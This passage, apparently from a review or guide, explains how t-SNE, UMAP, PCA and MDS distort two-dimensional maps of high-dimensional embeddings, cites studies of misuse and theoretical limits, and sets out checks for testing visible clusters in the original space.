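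Two items may give each other different weights u and w. UMAP combines them as u + w − uw, so weights of 0.44 and 0.5 become 0.72. It then arranges the map to minimize the cross-entropy between these combined weights v and similar weights m computed from the map:

Σ [ v ln(v/m) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m)) ]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other items apart. The program samples only a few of these other items for each update because there are too many to process. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points may pack on the map. It affects whether a cluster looks like a solid clump or a loose cloud, but not which items count as neighbours.

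The differences between the t-SNE and UMAP formulas for neighbour weights matter little. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Reviewer #2*, analysed the two methods in stages and found that UMAP differs mainly in how it places the points, not in how it models the relationships between items. De Bodt and colleagues agree, describing both methods as a balance between attraction among neighbours and repulsion among all points. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP showed large topics more distinctly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries within the region of the map that covers countries.

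Neither method guarantees a faithful map. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of what UMAP optimizes, warns against overconfidence in UMAP maps and recommends validating anything found in them by experiment.

### Seven tasks and the methods that suit them

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) sorted the uses of maps into seven tasks. Two of the researchers matched methods to tasks by reviewing earlier evaluations, giving more weight to user studies than to case studies. The table applies their result to the birdwatcher's photographs.

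| Task | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which photographs are most like this heron? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | Which photographs belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | Do the herons form one group or several? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Judging distances between points | How different are these two photographs? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging class separation | How far apart are herons and ducks? | PCA, MDS |
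| Judging distances between clusters | Are herons closer to cranes or to ducks? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging cluster density | Do herons vary more than ducks? | PCA, MDS |

The tasks divide this way because t-SNE and UMAP optimise for preserving which items are neighbours. The first three tasks need only that information, while the other four depend on how large the distances are.

A split concept is the easiest of the previous section's five kinds of mismatch to look for on a t-SNE or UMAP map. If herons form two clusters, the user can colour the points by background or by camera and see whether either explains the split. Merged concepts need more care because, according to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP show reasonably well how much two classes mix, but exaggerate the distance between classes that don't. Frogs scattered among birds on a UMAP map are therefore a useful warning that the model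 may be merging the two, but a wide gap between them is weak evidence that the model separates them well.

### What people read correctly from each map

Jeon and colleagues rely partly on a user study in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its 60 participants, nearly all graduate students, viewed maps that twelve methods had produced from eight datasets. The points were grey unless the task required marking a point or cluster in red. Participants drew a loop around their answer, and the researchers scored it on precision (the share of the circled points that belonged to the right cluster) and recall (the share of the right cluster that they circled). The datasets' class labels defined the true clusters, and distances and densities in the original space defined the right answers for the last two tasks.

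UMAP scored best for finding clusters, with 89 per cent on both measures, followed by t-SNE with 85 per cent on both. They also had the highest precision, 86 and 85 per cent, when participants had to say which cluster a marked point belonged to. The marked point was always hard to assign because it lay near the boundary of its cluster in the original space.

Averaged over all twelve methods, precision was 69 per cent for finding clusters and 67 per cent for assigning a point, but only 32 per cent for picking the cluster nearest to a given one and 29 per cent for picking the densest. A better method helps with the last two tasks, but people often get them wrong on any map.

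The results for distances between clusters only partly support the table. UMAP had the highest precision, 44 per cent against 39 for PCA, a significant difference, while PCA had higher recall, 74 per cent against 54. Xia and colleagues explain that recall is high and precision low when a map runs several clusters together, because people then circle the right cluster along with others. They had predicted that methods designed to preserve all distances would do better on this task, but rejected the prediction based on their data. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that people judge distances between clusters more accurately with methods like PCA. The density results agree better with the table. MDS did significantly better than t-SNE and UMAP, and the most precise method was t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE that few people use.

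Two features of the design favoured t-SNE and UMAP. First, in a preliminary study, 20 other people had picked the best of five settings for each adjustable method and dataset, after being told the number and sizes of the classes. PCA and MDS had no such settings. Second, the researchers picked datasets whose classes separate visibly with at least one method. The datasets had at most 1,083 items and 194 dimensions, so people would probably score lower at finding clusters among thousands of CLIP embeddings with no obvious groups.

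After the tasks, participants ranked the twelve maps of each dataset by how well the clusters separated. UMAP and t-SNE came first and second, and PCA and MDS tenth and eleventh. If people choose methods for their own work by the same preference, they will tend to use UMAP and t-SNE for every task, including those the two methods don't suit.

### The trouble with PCA and MDS on model embeddings

PCA and MDS are recommended for preserving distances, but they can produce uninformative maps of language-model embeddings. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets using two measures: the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that stay neighbours on the map, and the correlation between original and map distances. t-SNE scored highest on the first measure and PCA and MDS on the second, consistent with the table. But on the Wikipedia paragraphs, the only language-model embeddings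 among the four datasets, PCA and MDS produced a fuzzy cloud with little useful structure, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters that matched recognizable topics.

Both findings can be true, because one map can preserve distances better than others and still preserve them badly. The mouse brain cells are a favourable case for PCA and MDS, since two components held nearly half the variance. The PCA and MDS maps clearly showed three major classes of cell, while the t-SNE and UMAP maps showed about a dozen smaller families but not which class each belonged to. A PCA map of text holds only 6.6 per cent of the variance, so it can't show major classes in the same way. Average cosine similarities in the original space are a better guide than any map to whether herons are closer to cranes or to ducks in a CLIP model.

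Concepts that vary by degree are another difficult case for t-SNE and UMAP. In the map of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents can appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two. A photograph that is partly one concept and partly another could be misplaced in the same way. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, which change gradually over time. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke this change into clusters, while PHATE, a method based on random walks between neighbouring items, kept it as a continuous path. If the user's note describes a gradual property, such as how much of the picture is water, a row of separate clusters on a UMAP map doesn't show that the model represents that property as categories.

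### How researchers choose in practice

Jeon and colleagues searched visualization journals and conferences for papers published since 2008 to find out how often researchers pick an unsuitable method. They retrieved 312 papers and kept 136 that used a projection to support visual analysis. Two coders recorded each paper's methods, tasks and reasons. Their initial agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect), and they settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

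t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. About 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. Others argued that a method was popular or fast, and some cited faithfulness to the data for tasks where the method isn't faithful.

The coders counted a paper as misusing projection for a task if some or all of its methods did not suit that task. The results are charted without exact percentages, but most papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters used a suitable method. A substantially smaller share did so for the four tasks that involve distance, separation or density. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, but UMAP was misused in the largest share of the papers that used it. Around half of the papers that used PCA or MDS misused them. The pattern was similar among papers published after two well-known online guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

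For these figures, the coders judged suitability by the method alone, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. Settings matter, since a t-SNE map with a perplexity of 5 can support different conclusions from one with a perplexity of 50. The figures also measure how often researchers risked a wrong conclusion, whether or not they reached one. A paper could count as misuse even if its conclusion was right, for example because the researchers had confirmed it in the original space.

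Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why they choose t-SNE or UMAP. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to anything else. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of them could hardly tell the three apart. Five said fellow researchers had recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two said they followed such advice from advisers or senior colleagues without reservation. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. In separate interviews, five of eight projection experts blamed software, saying that t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries while practitioners struggle to find and run the alternatives.

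In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations of 78 projection methods in 21,249 papers from fields other than computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were cited most overall, but UMAP was in the top three only in biology and medicine. The researchers then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They conclude that scientists use simple linear projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, the reverse of what they see in visual analytics systems.

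Even so, Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretation was common, especially in the conclusions authors drew from the finished picture, so a preference for PCA doesn't solve the problem. They also describe scientists who first check that a map shows groups they already know about, take this as evidence that the data and the method are sound, and then use the same map to look for new groups. Someone inspecting embeddings this way would trust an unexpected cluster of herons because the ducks appeared where expected, but a map can be right about one part of the data and wrong about another.

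### densMAP, PaCMAP and UMATO

Several newer methods keep UMAP's emphasis on neighbours and restore some of the information it discards. densMAP adds a term to UMAP's objective that favours maps whose local density reflects that of the data, so a tight cluster of near-identical heron photographs should look smaller than a varied one. Jeon and colleagues recommend densMAP for analyses of both neighbours and density, and report that it preserves neighbours about as well as its competitors.

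PaCMAP and UMATO are designed to preserve the overall layout. Besides pulling nearest neighbours together, PaCMAP pulls moderately close items together, mainly in the early rounds, so that the broad arrangement forms first. UMATO first places a set of well-connected items to fix the overall shape, then fits the rest around them. Jeon and colleagues say that both methods represent distances between items better than UMAP does. Two of those four researchers, Jeon and Seo, also helped to develop UMATO, so an independent comparison on the user's own kind of embeddings would be better evidence than this endorsement.

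### Settings, starting positions and drawing

The right setting depends on the data. In the preliminary study by Xia and colleagues, the preferred perplexity for t-SNE ranged from 5 to 40 across the eight datasets, and the preferred number of neighbours for UMAP ranged from 4 to 16. Smaller values bring out smaller groups. If a collection contains only 12 herons, a perplexity of 50 makes every heron's neighbourhood include other birds, and the herons may not form a cluster even if the model represents them well.

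Eight of the 12 practitioners whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed had tuned t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four of the 12 did so without understanding what the settings do. If the birdwatcher draws ten maps and keeps the one where the herons stand apart, that separation reflects how the map was chosen more than how the model represents herons. It is better to choose a few settings before colouring the points by species, look at all the resulting maps, and select one using a quality score that ignores the labels.

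The starting positions also matter, because t-SNE and UMAP improve a layout step by step and can get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves. Two random starts can therefore put the same clusters in different places. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier research that found the start strongly affects how faithful the map is and recommended starting from the PCA coordinates. This gives the broad layout a sensible basis and makes the map easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the distances between clusters reliable, because later steps change them.

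Software could take over some of these decisions. A 2025 version of the paper by Jeon and colleagues recommended having a program choose the method and settings based on the dataset and the task. The 2026 version instead proposes automating the repetitive work but leaving the final choice to the user, since people who never configure a projection may not learn to recognize a bad one.

De Bodt and colleagues add some advice on preparing and drawing the map:

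- Many pipelines first reduce the data with PCA, often to about 50 components, to remove noise and save time. This can change the result if the discarded components hold much of the variance, so it's worth checking the share that remains.
- Both axes need the same scale. Plotting software often stretches a map to fill the window, which distorts every distance on it.
- t-SNE and UMAP maps should have no tick marks or axis names, because their directions and distances have no units.
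- Points drawn later cover earlier ones. Drawing them in random order prevents a large class from hiding a small one.
- Colouring the points by other recorded information, such as where and when someone took each photograph, can show that a cluster comes from the way the data was collected.
- The method, software version and settings belong in any report of the map, along with the range of settings tried.

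## What a two-dimensional map cannot preserve

A suitable method and good settings reduce the errors on a map but can't remove them, because a plane has too little room. It can hold at most three equidistant points, while a space of d dimensions can hold up to d + 1, as Li and Mossel recall in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026). Embeddings of 768 numbers could therefore place 769 photographs at equal distances from one another, but a map could keep only three of them equidistant.

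The error grows with the number of items. Suppose a model's embeddings of n photographs are all equally far apart, and the closest pair on the map is 1 cm apart. Discs 1 cm wide centred on the points don't overlap, so together they cover n times the area of one disc. If the two most distant points are D cm apart, the discs fit in a region at most D + 1 cm across, whose area is at most (D + 1)² times that of one disc. So D is at least √n − 1. With 10,000 photographs, some pair is at least 99 times as far apart on the map as another, although both pairs are equally far apart in the embedding space.

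Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found distortions of this kind in maps of single cells, where each cell is described by the activity of its genes. In groups of equidistant cells and groups of nearest neighbours, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest was 4 to 200 times as large on the map as in the original data. One dataset of mouse embryo cells contained more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight equidistant cells. UMAP scattered these groups in the same way whether their cells were all close together or all far apart in the original data.

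Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and conclude that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the lemma, which gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any dataset of that size. A particular dataset may need fewer, and 768-dimensional embeddings never need more than 768.

### Neighbours need room too

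t-SNE and UMAP give up long distances in order to keep neighbours together, so a fairer question is whether a plane has room for the neighbours. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat a dataset as a graph, with a link between every two items that are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is some radius r such that linked items are less than r apart and unlinked items are at least αr apart. If α is 1, a reader can recover all the links by drawing a circle of radius r around each point. A smaller α lets some unlinked items into the circle.

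A single item can make it impossible for a two-dimensional map to recover every neighbour relation correctly. Suppose a photograph shows a heron, a boat, a bridge, a dog, a child and a bicycle. Its neighbours are six simpler photographs, one of each thing, and no two of these are neighbours of each other. If neighbours on the map are points less than r apart, all six must be less than r from the first photograph and at least r from one another. At most five points can meet both conditions. With six, at least two lie in directions no more than 60 degrees apart from the first photograph, and two such points inside a circle of radius r around it are always less than r from each other.

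The main theorem extends this kind of argument to whole graphs. For any n above 82, all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on n items (at most 2 to the power −n/5) need a number of dimensions of at least

(log₂ n − 2) / (2 log₂(8/α))

and log₂ n dimensions, rounded up, are always enough. The requirement therefore grows without limit as the collection grows, while a map stays at two. The growth is slow, however. With 10,000 items and α equal to 1, the formula gives only 1.9. It also uses a generalized measure of dimension, based on how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one, by which a plane counts as 3. The formula itself rules out a plane only above about a million items. A second result is much stricter but covers only perfect recovery (α = 1) in ordinary Euclidean space. Almost all graphs then need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 items.

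"Almost all" here gives every possible graph equal weight, which is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether each pair of items are neighbours. In a typical graph of 10,000 photographs, each photograph then has about 5,000 neighbours, and two photographs that share a neighbour are no more likely to be neighbours than any other two. In real embeddings, however, analysts usually count 10 to 50 neighbours per item, and two photographs that are both close to a photograph of a heron can't be very far from each other.

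Snoeck and colleagues also analyse two kinds of graph that are closer to real data. In the first, every item has the same small number of random neighbours. The requirement still grows, roughly as log n divided by log log n, but for 10,000 items with ten neighbours each the explicit bound is only about 1.5. In the second, items fall into clusters, with many links inside a cluster and few between clusters. If every pair inside a cluster is linked and α is at most 1, the requirement depends on the number of clusters, not the number of items. With looser clusters, some of the growth with n returns. Nobody has shown which of these graphs a set of CLIP embeddings most resembles, and their paper leaves real datasets as an open question.

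Verma's lecture slides, *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, summarize the theorem as saying that any two-dimensional method must fail on almost all datasets. A map fails in this sense if it shows even one neighbourhood incorrectly. Chari and Pachter measured how much real maps lose by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Some of the loss occurred before the projection to two dimensions, because the preliminary reduction to 50 dimensions with PCA also lost many neighbours.

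### Adding a constant to every distance

A plane's lack of room doesn't explain why t-SNE maps so often show neat, well-separated islands. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to a property of the formula for neighbour probabilities. If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, each exponential in the formula changes to

exp(−(D² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−D²/2σ²)

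The first factor is the same for every neighbour. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

The heron photograph from the last section had three neighbours at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, with 2σ² = 1. Adding 100 to each gives the same probabilities:

| Neighbour | Squared distance | Exponential | p | Squared distance + 100 | Exponential (× 10⁻⁴⁵) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
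| First | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 | 101 | 13.7 | 0.71 |
| Second | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 | 102 | 5.03 | 0.26 |
| Third | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 104 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so the program also finds the same σ as before. After that, t-SNE uses only these probabilities, not the distances, so the possible maps are identical. Yet the third neighbour was twice as far away as the first, and now it is only 1.5 per cent farther away than the first.

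Multiplying all the distances by a constant makes no difference either, because σ grows in proportion. Because of these two properties, a t-SNE map doesn't show whether a difference in similarity is large or small. Suppose one model gives any two herons, or any two ducks, a cosine of 0.9 and any heron and duck a cosine of 0.1. A second model gives these pairs cosines of 0.51 and 0.50. Both produce the same t-SNE maps, though the second model barely distinguishes herons from ducks.

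This can hide a large change in the silhouette score. If squared distances are 1 within groups and 2 between them, the distances are 1 and 1.41, and the score is (1.41 − 1)/1.41 = 0.29. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.10 and lowers the score to 0.005. Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with a positive score has an "impostor", another dataset with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a score arbitrarily close to zero. A map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

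Such data could easily arise if each photograph had one extra number of its own, √50, in a position where all the others have 0. The squared distance between any two photographs would then rise by 50 + 50 = 100. Details unique to each photograph, such as the exact pattern of ripples or leaves, have roughly this effect when they are spread over many dimensions. If those details are noise, ignoring them helps, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance may be useful for this reason. A t-SNE map can reveal a real but weak difference between herons and ducks under a lot of irrelevant variation, though it can't show that the difference is weak.

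Bergam and colleagues tested this on real data, a standard set of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers each. They shrank the differences among the squared distances between cells, added a constant, and used classical MDS to find points with the new distances. The t-SNE map of the new points was almost indistinguishable from the original map and showed the same clear clusters, even though a chart of all the new pairwise distances was close to uniform. The order of the distances did not change, so each cell kept the same nearest neighbours in the same order. A gallery of nearest neighbours would therefore look the same for both datasets unless it printed the similarities next to the items.

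Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, but in tests on 1,000 artificial points in two groups, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps. UMAP has a related invariance. Adding a constant to the plain distances leaves its weights unchanged, because they depend on each neighbour's distance minus the distance to the nearest one. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cells and on the impostor, the clusters looked much the same but were in different positions.

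UMAP can also separate items that form no groups. *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Irizarry, 2024) applied it to 100 random points from a single bell-shaped distribution, and the map split them apart. Irizarry then mapped genetic data from Puerto Ricans and African Americans together with British, Spanish and Nigerian samples. UMAP put the two American populations into two distinct clusters. A PCA map spread them between the European and African samples without a clear break, which fits their mixed ancestry better.

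### Small differences that change the whole map

Any map that t-SNE can produce can also come from data whose items are equidistant to within any chosen tolerance. Adding a large constant to every squared distance in a dataset, then dividing by that constant, makes the items nearly equidistant without changing the dataset's t-SNE maps. Verma's slides illustrate these steps using unsquared distances of 5, 10 and 10 between three items. Adding 10,000 to each and dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010, the sides of an almost equilateral triangle.

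Two nearly identical datasets can have completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, each at distance 1 from all the others, and changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent. t-SNE produced very different shapes depending on the changes. They chose the changes deliberately, and random errors of the same size would probably not produce such clear shapes. But distances between high-dimensional embeddings are often close to equal, so small differences between them can determine most of what a viewer sees.

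When more than three items are exactly equidistant, the best two-dimensional t-SNE map is useless because it puts them all on the same spot. The original probabilities are all equal, so a perfect match needs equal distances on the map, and more than three points on a plane can be equidistant only if they coincide. Li and Mossel prove that this is the optimum. They also prove that the optimum for a large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere is almost as bad, with nearly all of them in one tiny region. In practice, the program may stop at a more spread-out arrangement before it reaches the optimum.

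Adding a single item can distort a map as much as changing all the distances. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE map showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed.

The average has this effect because it is unusually close to every point. If 400 points are all at squared distance 1 from one another, each is at a squared distance of only about 0.5 from their average. The average becomes every point's nearest neighbour, and at a perplexity of 30 it accounts for about 55 per cent of each point's neighbour probability. The remaining 45 per cent, spread over the other 399 points, is too little to hold the groups together. The average's share is even larger at lower perplexities.

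The same thing happened with a language model's embeddings. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each embedded as 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 artificial points, each an average of ten random articles and the centre of a large cluster, halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map. UMAP reacted less to a single added point, but several could still change its clusters considerably. Someone might add similar points to a birdwatcher's map without meaning any harm, such as the average embedding of each species as a label, or a text embedding averaged over many templates. It is safer to compute the map without such points and mark their positions afterwards.

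### Outliers that join the crowd

Items far from everything else have the opposite problem because t-SNE pulls them in. Each item's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away the neighbours are, so t-SNE pulls an isolated item towards its nearest neighbours as strongly as it pulls any other item towards its own. If the isolated item were far out on the map, the probabilities computed from its map distances would be much too small, and the next optimisation step would move it closer.

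Bergam and colleagues measure how isolated an item is by dividing the width of the empty band between it and all the other items by the diameter of those others. They prove that on a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset this number can't exceed about 3.27, even if it is a million in the original data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up surrounded by ordinary points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. When 1,100 distant outliers were added to a set of 2,225 news articles, the five topics still looked intact on the t-SNE map, even though about a third of the points had nothing to do with the topics around them. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE tended to place them at the edges.

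This conflicts with the advice of Jeon and colleagues, who list t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers. They may still show a small group of unusual items as a separate cluster, but an item that resembles nothing else can easily be placed among the herons. A better test is to compute each item's distance to its tenth nearest neighbour in the original space and list the items with the largest distances.

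### Overlaps and horseshoes on linear maps

PCA showed the outliers and was robust to the added point, but it can still mislead because it can shorten the distance between two items, though never lengthen it. If herons and ducks are well apart on the map, they are at least that far apart in the original space, but if they overlap, they may still differ in a direction that the map leaves out.

Li and Mossel give an example with ten clusters of 100 points each, whose centres are all equally far apart. t-SNE showed the clusters but PCA did not. Ten equidistant centres differ along nine equally important directions, and PCA keeps two of them, determined largely by chance. On average, the map therefore preserves only two ninths of the squared distance between centres. Chari and Pachter point out that PCA on equidistant points amounts to a random projection, which can suggest groups or outliers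 that aren't there.

No method can avoid false overlaps completely. Li and Mossel show that if you place many random points from a high-dimensional sphere on a map of fixed size, by any method, nearly every point will have a very close neighbour on the map that was not close to it originally.

PCA and MDS can also bend a simple order into an arch. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005. They defined the distance d between two members as the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Because small distances are more reliable than large ones, they replaced d by 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows, and then applied MDS. The result was two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

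The arches appear even if the members differ only in how far left or right they are. Suppose three members are in a row with 1 between neighbours, so the two at the ends should be 2 apart. If the distance measure levels off and gives 1.2 instead, no straight line fits all three distances, and MDS places the members in a triangle. With hundreds of members, the triangle becomes a smooth curve. Diaconis and colleagues prove that a single hidden order with distances that level off produces this shape. They cite many other examples, including an ecological survey of Belgium in which the order closely followed altitude.

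On an arch, the horizontal position determines the vertical one, so the second axis adds no information. A viewer may still read it as a measure of how moderate someone is, because the members at both ends are at the bottom and those in the middle are at the top. *Manifold learning*, a 2023 review, describes a related fault in methods that, like PCA, take their axes from the eigenvectors of a matrix. For items on a long, thin strip, the second coordinate can be just a curved function of the first. The map then shows a horseshoe and omits the strip's width, a real second property of the items.

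Cosine similarity can level off in the same way. A photograph that is half water and one that is all water may have a cosine of 0.7, but once two photographs have little in common, their cosine stays near 0 however different they become. If a PCA map of embeddings shows an arch, colouring the points by the gradual property in the user's note, such as the amount of water, helps check whether the map shows one concept or two. If the colour changes steadily from one end of the arch to the other, it shows one.

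### When t-SNE does show real clusters

Several proofs support the common experience that t-SNE finds groups. The earliest, in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (2017), covers SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, though Verma objects that the proof needs an unrealistically large number of clusters. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that well-separated clusters contract during early exaggeration, an opening phase in which the program multiplies the attraction between neighbours. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that the clusters also stay apart for a broad class of data made up of well-separated groups.

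These theorems state that clear clusters in the data lead to clear clusters on the map, but the impostors show that the converse is false. The proofs also assume an exaggeration that grows in proportion to the number of items, whereas Li and Mossel give 12 as the usual setting. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that real datasets often violate the assumptions about separation. They present several real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Tuning the settings didn't help. Neither did a better optimizer, because a layout that scores better on t-SNE's objective can show the clusters less well. Verma knew of no such theorems about UMAP, for or against.

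The proofs concern whole groups, so they are compatible with the limits on neighbours. Li and Mossel consider random points on a sphere after removing a thin band around the equator. They expect t-SNE to separate the two halves, in line with the proof by Arora and colleagues, but to place most points next to points from the same half that were not originally close to them. Similarly, a map of birds could correctly separate herons from ducks and still be wrong about which herons look most alike.

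### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP widely, which has led to a debate about using them on single-cell data. Chari and Pachter argue that the distortions make these maps counter-productive for exploring data. In one example, two methods of merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed. When they ranked cell types by their distance from each other, the correlation between the rankings on the map and in the original data was 0.4 or less.

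In their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping distances as accurate as possible. They then scored elephant-shaped maps on how well the maps preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. These maps did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on both measures, and sometimes better, so Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too.

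Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied only to this argument. They reproduced the scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of how well the maps preserve neighbours and groups. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, against less than 62 per cent on the PCA and elephant maps. Between 15 and 40 per cent of the neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were also among the cell's ten nearest in the original data, against under 5 per cent on the other two. So most of a cell's neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were of the right type, but most were not its nearest neighbours in the original data.

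One weakness of this test is that biologists had defined the cell types by clustering the same data. Chari and Pachter had already warned that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and mapping, so agreement isn't independent evidence. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and got the same result. This shows that the methods find real groups, but because the simulated data contained distinct types, it doesn't show that the methods never produce false ones.

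Both sides accept that maps distort distances, and both advise against using map positions in later calculations. They disagree about what a map should preserve. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this to mean that noise blurs high-dimensional distances and that a map may do better not to preserve them. But the same result would also be expected from the invariance that Bergam and colleagues describe, which makes weak clusters look strong. Whether the map has removed noise or exaggerated a difference depends on whether the variation it ignores matters to the user, which can't be determined from the map.

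The two sides also disagree about using maps to explore data. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, provided that people then test these in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, whose review Kobak also co-wrote, compare maps to microscopes and report that their own maps have exposed clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and wrong labels. Chari and Pachter had already argued that viewers who don't know which features are distortions will pick out whatever looks expected or appealing. They prefer to start with a specific question and measure the answer in the original space. Neither Lause and colleagues nor Chari and Pachter count how many of the ideas people get from maps hold up when tested in the original data, a figure that would settle this part of the argument.

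## Testing whether a visible pattern exists in the embedding

Anyone who sees a pattern on a map needs to test whether it also exists in the original space. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, reviewed 133 papers on the reliability of projections and found that the research focused more on new methods than on evaluation and interpretation.

Four checks are enough to test most patterns: measuring the pattern in the original space, scoring the map, repeating the projection, and projecting data with no structure. Each can give a reason to drop the pattern. Suppose the birdwatcher has 600 photographs, including 60 of herons, and the heron photographs form a separate cluster on a UMAP map.

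### Step 1: measure the pattern in the original space

| Seen on the map | Measure in the original space | Drop the pattern if |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Silhouette score, and the share of its items' neighbours that are also in it | Random groups or structureless data score as high |
| Gap between two groups | Silhouette score of the two groups | The score is close to 0 |
| Overlap of two groups | Share of each group's neighbours that come from the other | Few neighbours come from the other group |
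| Outlier | Distance to its k-th nearest neighbour | The distance is ordinary for the collection |

An item's silhouette score compares a, its average distance to the other items in its group, with b, its average distance to the items in the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A heron whose average distance is 0.9 to the other herons and 1.0 to the ducks scores 0.10. A group's score is the average of its items' scores. A group score near 0 means that, on average, the items are about as close to the other group as to their own.

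A simpler measure is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that have the same label. It is commonly called "neighborhood hit", including in *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a new projection method. If the embedding ignored species, about 10 per cent of a heron's neighbours would be herons, because 59 of the other 599 photographs show herons.

Checking nearest neighbours shows whether a model distinguishes the species, while the silhouette score shows how well separated they are. The previous section described two models that produce the same t-SNE maps. The first has cosines of 0.9 within species and 0.1 between them, and the second has 0.51 and 0.50. In both models, all of a heron's nearest neighbours are herons, but the silhouette score is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The analyst should therefore drop the claim of a wide gap for the second model, which barely distinguishes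 the species.

A low silhouette score can also come from a group's shape. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) notes that the score is more reliable when clusters are convex and not nested inside one another. If herons form a long, curved band, the average distance within the group is large because the two ends are far apart. Comparing each heron's distance to the nearest other heron with its distance to the nearest duck distinguishes this from a weak difference between herons and ducks, since in a band the nearest heron is much closer. The study computes its silhouette scores on the 2D map, so they describe the map rather than the embedding.

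No fixed silhouette score counts as high. According to *Cluster-Label Matching* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025), the score can compare different labellings of one dataset but is not designed to compare datasets. With species labels, the analyst can shuffle the labels 99 times and drop the pattern if several shuffled versions score as high as the real one. This test is too lenient for a cluster that someone has circled on the map, because neighbouring dots nearly always represent items that are more alike than a random set. Step 4 provides a fairer comparison.

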